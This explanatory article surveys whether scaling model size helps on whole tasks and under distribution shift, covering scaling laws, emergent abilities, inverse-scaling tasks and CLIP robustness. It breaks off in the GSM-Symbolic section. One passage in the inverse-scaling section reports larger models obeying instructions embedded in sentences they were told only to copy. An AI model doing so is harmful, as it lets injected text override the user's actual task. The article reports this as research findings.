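# Limits of parameter scaling on multi-step, multimodal and tool-using tasks

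## What does adding parameters do, and what would count as a limit?

Parameter scaling means improving a neural network by making it bigger. A neural network is a long calculation whose result depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and its size is the number of parameters it has. Training adjusts them step by step until the network's output comes close to the examples in its training data. Since about 2020, developers of language models, which are networks that predict text, have treated increasing size as one of the main uses for a larger budget, because error on text like the training text falls smoothly and predictably as size goes up. Whether the gain carries over to tasks with many steps, images, software tools, robots and situations unlike the training data depends a good deal on what one means by error and by a limit.

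### What a bigger network does better

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training loss measures the model's average error in these predictions. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a large body of text. A loss of zero would mean that the model was certain and right every time. A loss of 1.9 means that it typically gave the right token a probability of about 15 percent, which is far above chance with a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens.

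Nearly all current language models are Transformers, stacks of similar layers that pass along a list of numbers for each token. The length of that list is the network's width. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) give the parameter count of a standard Transformer, excluding the table that turns tokens into numbers, as roughly 12 times the number of layers times the square of the width. Doubling the number of layers therefore doubles the count, while doubling the width quadruples it. They also found that, at a fixed parameter count, varying the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 changed the loss only slightly.

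The fact that more parameters help is better established than the reason they do. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), a researcher's blog post, gives the intuitive explanation that a trained model is a compressed copy of the distribution of its data, and that the copy's detail depends partly on the model's capacity. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) gives a more exact account, based on a toy model. Language contains far more features worth representing (topics, grammatical roles, names) than a network has dimensions of width, so the network stores many features in overlapping directions, which is called superposition. Overlapping features interfere with one another, which adds to the loss. In a space of width m, two random directions have a squared overlap of 1/m on average, so this part of the loss should halve when the width doubles. In *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*,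 Liu adds that extra layers reduce error mainly by averaging, much as the average of several noisy estimates is more accurate than a single one.

If depth grows in proportion to width, the parameter count grows as the cube of the width m, so a loss that falls as 1/m falls as the parameter count to the power of about −0.33. This is suggestively close to the exponent of 0.34 that experimenters fitted to real models, given below, but *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, warns against reading too much into such matches. The 1/m prediction changes when some features are much rarer than others, and the supporting measurements on real language models cover only the output layer, so they do not identify what drives the loss through the rest of the network.

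Once mixture-of-experts models spread, model size became two numbers, total parameters and active parameters. In these models, each layer has many parallel blocks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. If the router picks 2 of 64 experts, the token passes through one thirty-second of the expert parameters. Total parameters are all the parameters the model stores. Active parameters are those used to process a given token, and they largely determine how much compute that takes.

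Total and active parameters both affect loss, so a claim about whether size helps needs to specify which count it means. Which count seems more useful to increase depends on what the experimenter holds fixed. *Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints* (2026) finds that loss falls as a power law in total parameters, but that among models with the same total, those that use a larger share of their experts do better. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) holds training computation fixed at each of five budgets and finds that sparser models, which have more total parameters but fewer active ones, do better. In *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025) trained families of models with 8 to 256 experts per layer on the same 125 billion tokens. Training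 loss kept falling as they added experts, but results on school mathematics problems could get worse past a certain point.

### The law, with numbers

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts loss from parameter count, amount of data or computation. Kaplan and colleagues published the first influential scaling laws for language models, fitted to networks with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters. When data and training time were plentiful, loss followed a power law in parameter count, and each doubling of the parameters reduced loss by about 5%. They therefore recommended that a developer with ten times the computation make the model about 5.5 times larger and the training text only 1.8 times longer.

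Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, came to a different view after training more than 400 models of 70 million to over 16 billion parameters. They summarised the results in a formula that has been the field's reference point since:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss at the end of training, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is not fully predictable. A/N^a is the extra loss from having only N parameters, however well one trains them. B/D^b is the extra loss from training for a finite time on a finite sample of text. The constants A and B and the exponents a and b are fitted, and the exponents determine how fast each extra loss shrinks as N and D grow.

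The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the parameter term is 0.083, the data term is 0.163 and the total loss is about 1.94. Making the model ten times larger while using the same data cuts the parameter term by more than half, to 0.038, but the loss only falls to about 1.89, because most of it comes from terms that don't depend on model size. The typical probability given to the correct next token rises from 14.4 to 15.1 percent. An infinitely large network trained on the same text would still have a loss of 1.85.

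These constants should be used only to show the shape of the curve, because a later team had to correct them. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points by reading positions and colours off a published scatter plot, and refitted the same formula. The original constants fitted badly because the paper had rounded them too coarsely and because the fitting program had stopped before it reached the best values, which one of the lead authors later confirmed. The published fit implies an optimum of about 70 training tokens per parameter at the scale of Hoffmann's largest model, whereas the refit gives about 20, in line with the original paper's other two methods. The correction mainly changed E and the data exponent. The parameter term barely moved, so the tenfold increase in size still lowers the loss by about 0.045.

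| Parameters | Training tokens | Parameter term (published) | Data term (published) | Loss, published constants | Loss, refitted constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 280 billion | 0.3 trillion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 | 2.00 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| 700 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.038 | 0.163 | 1.89 | 1.93 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.81 | 1.89 |
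| unlimited | 1.4 trillion | 0 | 0.163 | 1.85 | 1.89 |

The top two rows are real models. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train Chinchilla, a model a quarter of the size, on more than four times as much text. By the formula, Chinchilla's smaller size raises the loss by 0.03, and its additional text lowers it by almost 0.09. Chinchilla beat Gopher on nearly everything they measured, including 51 of the 57 subjects in a broad exam-style test. The developers of the largest models of the day had been using too many parameters and too little text for the computation they had. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview, puts GPT-3 and Gopher at only one or two tokens per parameter, against the 20 that Hoffmann's results recommend. It also notes that 20 is the right ratio only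 for getting the lowest loss from a fixed amount of training computation. Developers now often go far beyond it on purpose, to get a small model that is cheap to run.

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed their disagreement with Kaplan's team to how that team had scheduled the learning rate, the size of the training steps. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, instead traced it mainly to Kaplan's team leaving the token table out of the parameter count. That table holds a large share of a small model's parameters. Pearce and Song trained five tiny models and analysed them both ways. When they counted all parameters, the best model size grew as computation to the power 0.49, close to Hoffmann's 0.50. When they left the table out, the exponent was 0.74, close to Kaplan's 0.73. Changing the training schedule made much less difference.

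Researchers are still revising the formula. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a different form that, on one full grid of training runs, cuts the error in predicting larger models to about a third of that of Hoffmann's form, though the two are nearly equal on the most distant predictions. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, survey the field's fits and point out that the choice of equation, the training set-up and the optimisation method can each change the fitted law, and with it a study's conclusions. In all of these versions, loss falls by less and less as size increases, and increasing size alone cannot bring it below a floor determined by the data.

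### Familiar cases, unfamiliar cases and new combinations

All of these losses are measured on the kind of text that the model trained on. Suppose someone trains a program to read receipts from a few local supermarkets. Next week's receipts from the same shops are in-distribution, meaning that they contain the same kinds of cases in the same proportions as the training data. Receipts from a foreign chain with another layout are a distribution shift, a difference between the cases in training and the cases in use. A change in proportions alone is also a shift, for example when gift vouchers are rare for most of the year but common in December.

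Systematic generalisation means handling new combinations of parts that the model learned separately. For example, the program may have seen many discounted items and many items sold by weight, but never a discounted item sold by weight. A person who understands both rules can easily read a line that combines them, but a program that has only matched whole lines to earlier ones may fail.

Kaplan and colleagues ran a limited test beyond the training distribution. They trained models only on web pages, then also measured loss on books, Wikipedia and other text. As the models grew, loss on these other sources fell in parallel with loss on web pages, but stayed higher by a small margin that grew very slowly. Larger models therefore did better on the other sources too, but size did not close the gap. Whether that gap counts as a limit depends on the definition.

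### Three things that "limit" can mean

The simplest kind of limit is a plateau, where performance stops rising or starts to fall past some size. Hoffmann's formula has no true plateau, because the parameter term keeps shrinking as models grow, but with fixed data it comes close to one. At 1.4 trillion training tokens, adding parameters beyond 700 billion would lower the predicted loss by less than 0.04, however large the model became. Scores on particular tasks can stall or fall, as the mathematics results of Nakamura and colleagues did. Establishing a plateau requires testing several sizes, ideally extending well past the apparent peak, because a single disappointing large model may just be badly trained.

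A persistent gap is a different finding, and it can occur while models steadily improve. Larger models do better on both familiar and unfamiliar cases, but the gap between the two remains, as with Kaplan's web pages and books. A good part of the disagreement over whether scaling "works" arises because some people look at scores on unfamiliar cases, which improve at every size, and others look at the gap, which does not shrink. Researchers have to measure both kinds of case at every size to tell whether the gap is closing.

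Scaling may also reach a limit of affordability, where performance has risen with size in every model tested, but so slowly that nobody can afford the next useful improvement. With an exponent of 0.34, halving the parameter term requires a model nearly eight times larger. A larger model also needs more text to be worth training, so the training cost grows faster than the model's size. Hoffmann and colleagues projected that training a one-trillion-parameter model optimally would take 21 trillion tokens and 221 times the computation used for Gopher. A ten-trillion-parameter model would take 216 trillion tokens and more than 22,000 times Gopher's computation.

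An affordability limit, however, changes as prices change. Lu (2026), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI*, argues that computation in these laws should be read as an abstract amount of work, independent of how a developer carries it out, and that this helps explain why progress has stayed economically worthwhile despite diminishing returns. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the computation needed for a given level of performance has halved roughly every eight months, a figure that *When will language models be good enough?* cites in arguing for smaller models. At that rate, a result that is too expensive today would cost an eighth as much in two years. A plateau or a gap would not disappear merely because computation got cheaper.

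### Two kinds of comparison

A controlled size comparison uses models that differ in parameter count and in as little else as possible. A generation comparison uses a released model and its successor, which usually differ in data, training method, time spent reasoning before the answer and surrounding software, as well as in size. Generation comparisons can therefore overstate the effect of size. If performance per unit of computation doubles every eight months for reasons other than size, as estimated above, a model released two years after its predecessor could score higher with no added parameters. Comparing released models can also understate the effect of size. In 2022 Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, outperformed released models with 175, 178, 280 and 530 billion, so a reader who ranked those five by size and score might have wrongly concluded that adding parameters lowers performance.

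A controlled comparison removes most of these rival explanations, but changing "as little else as possible" can mean holding either the training data or the computation fixed. If the data is fixed, the larger model normally reaches a lower loss but also uses more computation, so the comparison shows whether extra capacity helps. If the computation is fixed, the larger model trains on less text, and the comparison shows whether extra capacity is the best use of that computation. Hoffmann and colleagues made the second comparison at nine compute budgets, and each time loss fell with size, reached a minimum and rose again. Even a well-controlled study can answer the wrong one of these two questions for the purpose at hand.

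Large-scale comparisons are never fully controlled either. Chinchilla and Gopher also differed in their optimiser, how they split text into tokens and the mix of their training text. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledged that these were their only two comparable large runs, and that Chinchilla's training text, being four times larger, was more likely to include some test material. Even so, such a pair is far better evidence about the effect of size than any two successive commercial releases.

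The companies behind the leading closed models generally do not publish parameter counts, so outsiders cannot tell whether a new release is larger than the last one, or by how much. Companies are also disclosing less about other details. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclose, and the average fell to 40 out of 100 from 58 the year before, although the index had also changed its criteria and its list of companies. Training data and training computation were among the least disclosed topics, and outsiders would need to know about both to separate the effect of size from everything else. Most results on the newest models are therefore generation comparisons, even when a headline credits a single cause such as size.

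The better evidence comes mainly from research models and from families of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and count. These tend to be smaller or older than the best closed systems. Knowing the sizes does not guarantee a clean comparison, because outsiders often cannot check whether two models of different sizes in the same family were also trained on different data. Three of the most influential open developers, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, averaged only 30 on the index.

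## Does a smooth fall in loss predict success on whole tasks?

Loss is an average over many tokens, most of which have little to do with any particular task. A model can lower its loss by getting better at predicting names or punctuation, while its score on an arithmetic test depends on a handful of digits. Loss also reflects every small rise in the probability of the correct token, whereas most tests score an answer only as right or wrong. For both reasons, loss can fall smoothly while a test score stays flat, jumps or even drops.

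### Success on a task with many parts

Suppose a task has n parts, and a model gets each part right with probability p, independently of the others. It gets all n parts right with probability p^n. For a task with ten parts, the model succeeds 35% of the time if p is 0.90, 60% if p is 0.95 and 90% if p is 0.99. The same formula applies to repeated attempts at a task when every attempt must succeed.

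Because loss is a negative logarithm, the probability p of getting a single token right is e^(−loss), and the probability of getting n tokens right is e^(−n × loss). Halving the loss therefore raises the success rate to its square root. The table shows success rates for a ten-token answer with only one correct form, such as a long sum. Loss can approach zero on this kind of answer because it is fully predictable.

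| Loss per token | Chance that one token is right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 37% | 6.3 | 0.005% |
| 0.50 | 61% | 3.9 | 0.7% |
| 0.25 | 78% | 2.2 | 8% |
| 0.125 | 88% | 1.2 | 29% |
| 0.063 | 94% | 0.6 | 54% |
| 0.031 | 97% | 0.3 | 73% |

If this loss fell with model size as fast as the parameter term in Hoffmann's formula, each row would need a model nearly eight times as large as the one in the row above. The number of wrong tokens falls steadily down the table, while the last column stays near zero for two rows and then rises quickly.

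Real errors are not independent, so p^n is only a rough guide to whole-task success. Mistakes tend to cluster in hard questions, which makes whole-task success higher than the formula predicts. In the extreme case, a model gets every part right on 90% of tasks and every part wrong on the rest. Its average accuracy per part is 90%, and it succeeds on 90% of tasks, while the formula gives 35% for ten-part tasks.

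### The dispute over sudden gains

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that it could not have been predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. They collected dozens of cases. In OpenAI's GPT-3 family, scores on three-digit addition and subtraction stayed near zero until the model had 13 billion parameters, while in Google's LaMDA family, similar arithmetic required 68 billion parameters.

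Wei and colleagues' most telling case is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance when given one example, and its developers suspected that the architecture or training objective was the cause. Google's PaLM later rose clearly above chance between 62 and 540 billion parameters, without the redesign they had suggested. A flat score across several sizes is therefore weak evidence that larger models won't improve. Wei and colleagues also point out that better training data can lower the size at which an ability appears.

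Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring produces the jump. They scored GPT-3 models' answers to two-digit multiplications and four-digit additions in two ways. When only fully correct answers counted, ability seemed to appear suddenly in the larger models. When they counted how many tokens had to be inserted, deleted or replaced to correct each answer, performance improved smoothly with size. The last two columns of the table differ in the same way.

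Schaeffer and colleagues also found that short tests make small models look less capable than they are. A model in the table's second row has about an even chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 questions. When they generated more questions, every GPT-3 model they tested scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules. One requires an exact match with the right answer, and the other gives a point only if the model assigns the right option the highest probability.

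The same answers can yield a jump or a smooth curve depending on how they are scored, so a jump in the score is not evidence of a jump inside the model. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that this does not rule out abilities appearing suddenly. All-or-nothing scoring can still be the right choice. Someone who needs a correct invoice total has no use for one with a single wrong digit, so the last column is the one that matters to them.

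The reply also leaves the forecasting problem largely unsolved. A multiple-choice answer is a single choice, so p^n cannot explain a jump in the score. Schaeffer and colleagues attribute such jumps to the right option becoming more probable than the others, and they removed LaMDA's jumps by scoring the probabilities themselves. But a smooth curve drawn afterwards doesn't show at what model size the right option will overtake the others. Wei and colleagues had already seen that loss on the right answers improved in small models whose scores were flat, and they noted that this did not let them predict the size at which scores would rise sharply.

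Some thresholds exist however the task is scored. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a Transformer needs a minimum number of layers to solve at a given difficulty. Because the problem is artificial, it shows that real thresholds can exist but not that they are common in language models.

### How often task scores follow a predictable curve

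Developers could forecast a large model's abilities from small, cheap models if a simple formula could convert loss into a task score. The usual formulas assume a straight-line relationship between the score and some transformation of the loss, such as its exponential. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39%) closely followed such a line.

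On some of the other 28 tasks, scores fell as loss improved, and on others they changed direction. Some improved with too much scatter for a useful forecast, and some had no visible trend. The rest stayed flat and then rose steeply, like the scores in the last column of the table. Models do get better at these last tasks with scale, so 39% is the share of tasks with predictable gains, and the share with any gain is higher.

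Part of the irregularity comes from how researchers measure. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that two research teams had both used. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, rose and fell in one team's results and followed a clean curve in the other's, but the teams had offered different numbers of answer choices. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, showed no trend in one set of results because those models covered too narrow a range of losses. For a third test, one team's evaluation software included a copy with some answers marked wrongly. The text used to measure loss also matters. On one task, switching from web pages to program code reversed which of two training datasets looked better. Lourie and colleagues say their result describes current practice and that better methods may improve on it.

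Average loss can also hide differences between models, since two models can have the same average and be good at different things. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that a common family of forecasting formulas assumes that average loss is enough to predict every task. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, ranked 18 models of 0.6 to 70 billion parameters by their loss on web text and compared that ranking with their ranking on six hard reasoning tests. The average correlation was 0.36, where 1 would be perfect agreement. A combination of finer measures, taken token by token as the models read worked solutions, reached 0.81, although fitting it required scores from other tests.

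Those 18 models came from six families with different training recipes. Loss is a much better guide in a controlled size comparison. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites work by Mayilvahanan and colleagues showing that loss corresponds to capability across changes in scale and architecture, as long as the training data stay the same. This is compatible with the 39%, because two models with equal loss may have equal scores on a task even if the curve linking loss to score is flat in one stretch and steep in another. Forecasting is difficult because results from small models may not reveal the shape of the rest of the curve.

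### Tasks on which larger models did worse

Language models can also get worse at a task as they grow. The Inverse Scaling Prize was a public contest to find such tasks. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports 99 submissions, of which 11 won a prize. Human checkers agreed with the intended answers at least 98% of the time, so these were not trick questions for people. Because the contest selected for failures, it shows that such tasks exist but not how common they are. The organisers awarded only third prizes, partly because no entry made a strong case that the failure would have serious real-world consequences.

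In Memo Trap, one of the winners, the model must end a quotation with an unexpected word. For example, it has to complete "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy", choosing between that and the familiar "fonder". Larger models have memorized the saying better, and in most model families they picked the familiar ending more often. The same memorization that lowers loss on ordinary text therefore causes failures on this task.

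In another task, Hindsight Neglect, the model must judge whether a person was right to take a bet. The prompt begins with ten solved examples, in which every good bet happens to win and every bad bet loses. The test question then describes someone who takes a bet with a 94% chance of losing 50 dollars and a 6% chance of gaining 5, and wins. The right answer is that taking the bet was a bad decision. Small models perform at about chance, but many larger ones follow the pattern in the examples, treat the win as evidence of a good decision, and consistently answer wrong.

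Both tasks contain an easier task that a model can mistake for the real one. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) suggested in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* that a medium-sized model is just capable enough to do the easier task, while a larger one can ignore it. They tested PaLM, which at 540 billion parameters was about twice the size of the largest model in the contest. As model size increased, performance fell and then rose again on six of the eleven tasks, got worse on four, and improved throughout on one. The table gives the percentage of right answers on five of the tasks. Its last column is for prompts with one example worked out in steps, which lead the model to write intermediate steps before its answer (a chain of thought).

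| Task | 1 billion | 8 billion | 62 billion | 540 billion | 540 billion, with chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memo Trap | 54.6 | 33.5 | 31.0 | 40.2 | 82.5 |
| Hindsight Neglect | 46.7 | 20.0 | 44.8 | 88.3 | 97.1 |
| Redefine (use a familiar symbol in a new sense) | 71.5 | 64.7 | 56.7 | 44.1 | 71.4 |
| Modus Tollens (a simple logical inference) | 100.0 | 0.0 | 57.7 | 76.0 | 99.99 |
| Repetitive Algebra | 22.0 | 39.9 | 44.6 | 90.6 | 64.5 |

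The three larger PaLM models were trained on the same 780 billion tokens, so they allow a good controlled comparison of size. The smallest was trained on only 40 billion tokens, and its perfect score on Modus Tollens means little because the right answer to every question in that test is "yes". From 8 to 540 billion parameters, increasing size alone raised the score on Hindsight Neglect from 20% to 88%, but the score on Memo Trap barely recovered and the score on Redefine kept falling. An upturn does not mean that a model has solved the task. Adding a single solved example to the prompt made all four declining curves flat or U-shaped, which suggests that the models had often misread the task rather than lacked the ability to do it.

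Performance can also rise with scale and then fall. One prize-winning task asks a model to copy or capitalise sentences and ignore any instructions inside them. McKenzie and colleagues found that models first improved as training computation grew, because they learned to copy. Beyond a certain point they got worse, because they started to obey the instructions in the sentences.

### The same tasks with newer models

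OpenAI's GPT-4 got nearly everything right on Modus Tollens and Repetitive Algebra, and did well on Hindsight Neglect. On Memo Trap it scored below chance and below every GPT-3 model. Gema, Hägele and colleagues later tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini, which can reason at length before answering, on nine of the winning tasks in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025). All three scored above 98% on Modus Tollens at every reasoning length, and most were nearly perfect on Hindsight Neglect and Repetitive Algebra. However, Claude Sonnet 4 did worse on Memo Trap with extended reasoning than without it.

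Most of the old failures on these tasks have therefore disappeared, but increased model size may not be the reason. Gema and colleagues varied the length of the reasoning, not the number of parameters, and the developers have not published the models' sizes. The contest's datasets have also been public for years, so newer models may have been trained on the questions.

Among open models, whose sizes are known, larger ones still sometimes do worse than smaller ones. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) identifies 115 problems in standard tests on which larger models do worse, from about 4% of the problems in a science and mathematics set to 11% in BoolQ. On these problems, Llama models with up to 13 billion parameters scored between 48% and 68%, and those with 70 to 405 billion scored between 41% and 54%. Selecting problems that larger models failed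 will exaggerate the difference, because some of those failures are due to chance, but the pattern also appeared in the Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families. The paper's remedy is to make the models answer briefly. If that is enough to put the larger models ahead, they already had the ability and lost marks because of how they answered.

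## Do larger models hold up when the data change?

Larger models tend to do better on both familiar and unfamiliar data, so a higher score after a distribution shift may only mean that the model is more accurate in general. To test whether size also makes models less sensitive to the shift itself, researchers have to separate that effect from general accuracy. They have done so most thoroughly for image classifiers, which sort pictures into categories.

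### Robustness beyond general accuracy

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, plotted each classifier's accuracy on familiar photographs against its accuracy on shifted ones. The ordinary classifiers lay almost exactly on one line, so accuracy on familiar photographs predicts accuracy on shifted ones. (The line is straight on a scale that stretches out accuracies near 0% and 100%.) Effective robustness is the accuracy on shifted data beyond what this line predicts:

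effective robustness = shifted accuracy − β(familiar accuracy)

Here β stands for the line. In the invented example below, ordinary classifiers that get 75% of familiar photographs right get 63% of the shifted ones right, and those that get 80% of familiar photographs right get 69% of the shifted ones right.

| Model | Familiar photographs | Shifted photographs | Line predicts | Effective robustness |
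|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small classifier | 75% | 63% | 63% | 0 |
| Larger classifier | 80% | 69% | 69% | 0 |
| Small classifier with different training | 75% | 69% | 63% | 6 points |

The larger classifier does better on shifted photographs only because it does better on photographs in general. The differently trained classifier gets the same score on shifted photographs without improving on familiar ones, so its training has made it less sensitive to the shift.

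Taori and colleagues tested 204 models on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 categories, and on several sets whose images differ from ImageNet's. One of these, ImageNetV2, contains new photographs that another team gathered using ImageNet's original procedure. Classifiers make clearly more mistakes on the new photographs, though people do about equally well on both sets. The 78 models with standard training ranged from AlexNet, a network from 2012, to the much newer EfficientNet family. Their accuracy on ImageNet predicted their accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly. Years of changes in size and design had raised accuracy on both sets, but accuracy on ImageNetV2 rose only about as much as the gains on ImageNet predicted.

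In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) varied size more deliberately. They trained classifiers on small images and changed settings within each model family, including network size. The models stayed on one line relating accuracy on the original data to accuracy on the shifted data, and this line accounted for 99% of the variation in shifted accuracy. Longer training and more data of the same kind also moved models along the line. The same pattern held for satellite images from later years than the training data.

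Some shifts produce no such line. In one of Miller's tests, models had to find tumours in tissue slides from a hospital missing from the training data. Models that were 95% accurate on slides from familiar hospitals scored between about 50%, no better than guessing, and 95% on the new ones. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) found that enlarging standard classifiers had no effect on these slides, and that on satellite images only the step from a 50-layer to a 101-layer network helped.

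Newer measurements from *CNS-Bench* (2025) allow a nearly controlled comparison of model sizes. The benchmark tests classifiers on images that are altered by gradually increasing amounts while the object stays the same. The ConvNeXt models in the table were trained only on ImageNet, and the large one has roughly seven times as many parameters as the tiny one.

| Model | Accuracy without a shift | Accuracy under the strongest shift |
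|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt, tiny | 92% | 77% |
| ConvNeXt, small | 92% | 80% |
| ConvNeXt, base | 93% | 79% |
| ConvNeXt, large | 93% | 80% |
| CLIP, base | 87% | 81% |
| CLIP, large | 87% | 82% |

The first increase in size raised ConvNeXt's accuracy under the strongest shift by 3 points, but further increases did not improve it. The two CLIP models start well below ConvNeXt and end slightly above it, so their robustness must come from something other than higher general accuracy.

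### Why CLIP rose above the line

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the web to recognise which text belongs with which image. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares it with short phrases such as "a photo of a banana" and picks the closest match. It can therefore classify ImageNet's test images without having trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs. Used this way, CLIP models shrank the gap between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy on shifted photographs by up to 75%.

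Taori's study had already provided some evidence that training data matters. The only models with some effective robustness on several natural shifts had been trained on far more images than ImageNet contains, but the gains were small and uneven. A network trained on a billion Instagram images was 1.5 points above the line, while one trained on 300 million images from another collection was slightly below it. CLIP's gain was much larger, but CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in several ways, so its success did not show which differences mattered.

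In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tried to isolate the cause of CLIP's robustness. They could rule out model size because Radford's team had found that neither the size nor the architecture of its CLIP models affected their robustness. They could also rule out the number of images, since models trained on random fractions of a dataset show the same relationship between accuracy on the original test data and accuracy on the changed data. The remaining possible causes were the captions, the phrases used at test time, the method of training by matching images with captions, and the mixture of training images.

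To test the effect of training on captions, Fang and colleagues recovered the original text for 463,622 ImageNet photographs from the photo-sharing site Flickr. They trained a CLIP model on the photographs with this text, and an ordinary classifier on the same photographs with category labels. For a given accuracy on ImageNet, the two models were about equally accurate on changed data, and both were far less accurate there than OpenAI's CLIP.

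They then ran the opposite test on about 15 million Flickr images, a collection on which CLIP training produces robust models. They trained a network on the images alone and taught it categories by searching the captions for category names, which worked for only 11% of the images. This network scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted sets. A CLIP model trained on all the images and captions scored 37.9% and 19.9%. The network without a language model was therefore about as robust as one would expect a CLIP model with the same ImageNet accuracy to be.

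Neither changing the test-time phrases nor matching-based training on ImageNet meaningfully improved robustness. Fang and colleagues concluded that CLIP's robustness comes almost entirely from its more diverse training images. However, their experiments compare whole datasets, which differ in more than diversity.

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, tested the effect of diversity by changing which image styles the training set contained, while keeping the model and training process the same and the amount of data roughly equal. A CLIP model trained almost entirely on natural photographs recognised 19.5% of the test sketches. Adding clip art, paintings and other styles, but no sketches, raised this to 30.1%. A model that had also seen sketches of the tested categories reached 44.3%. Diversity alone accounted for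 a little over two fifths of the difference between the worst and best training sets. The added styles helped little with very crude line drawings, and seeing sketches of some categories did not always help with sketches of others.

Language may still contribute to robustness. Kempf and colleagues found that CLIP models consistently beat ordinary classifiers trained on a similar variety of styles, perhaps because captions carry more information than labels. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) goes further, arguing that the language part of such models is probably a cause of their robustness, because image-text models took 14 of the top 15 places for accuracy on shifted images. However, the ranked models were trained on different images, so the ranking is weaker evidence of cause than Fang's matched experiments.

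CLIP's robustness also has clear limits. When Radford and colleagues adapted CLIP using ImageNet's labelled photographs, its ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points, but its average accuracy on the shifted sets fell slightly. On handwritten digits, CLIP scored only 88%, below a very simple method that works directly on the pixels. Its training data contained almost no similar images. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that CLIP was generally no more robust than standard classifiers to shifts other than natural ones. Broad training data probably helps largely because it covers more kinds of images, and it helps much less with kinds it doesn't cover.

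In later tests of image-text models, larger models were more accurate on average, but the share of categories on which they failed badly hardly changed. In *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?* (2026), accuracy on sketches of ImageNet objects rose with size from 48% to 61% in the CLIP family and from 66% to 73% in the newer SigLIP family. Each model also returned a list of possible categories, long enough to include the right one at a chosen rate. For 10 to 13% of categories, models of every size left the right one off the list more often than chance could explain.

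Larger models can give less stable answers than smaller ones. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) laid text over the images in a test of college-level questions and counted how often a model changed its answer. Qwen3-VL, an open family of models that answer questions about images, changed its answer 25% of the time with 2 billion parameters, 49% with 4 billion, and 39% with either 8 or 32 billion. Accuracy without the added text rose from 36% with 2 billion parameters to 44% with 8 billion, so a more accurate model is not necessarily more stable. A low rate of change is not always a strength, because a weak model may give stable answers partly by making little use of the image.

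### School mathematics with new names and numbers

In text, a distribution shift can be as small as a new name in a word problem. If a model can work out how many eggs Anna has when she buys 4 boxes of 6, it should also be able to work out how many Omar has when he buys 7 boxes of 9, even if the problem adds that two of the boxes are blue. If it fails on the altered versions, it may have memorised the published problem or a very similar one.

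In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) took 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics questions, and made 50 variants of each by changing names and numbers. In separate tests, they made the problems harder or added irrelevant clauses. They reported that 25 models of all kinds tended to do worse on the variants than on the originals, and took this as evidence that language models do not really reason.

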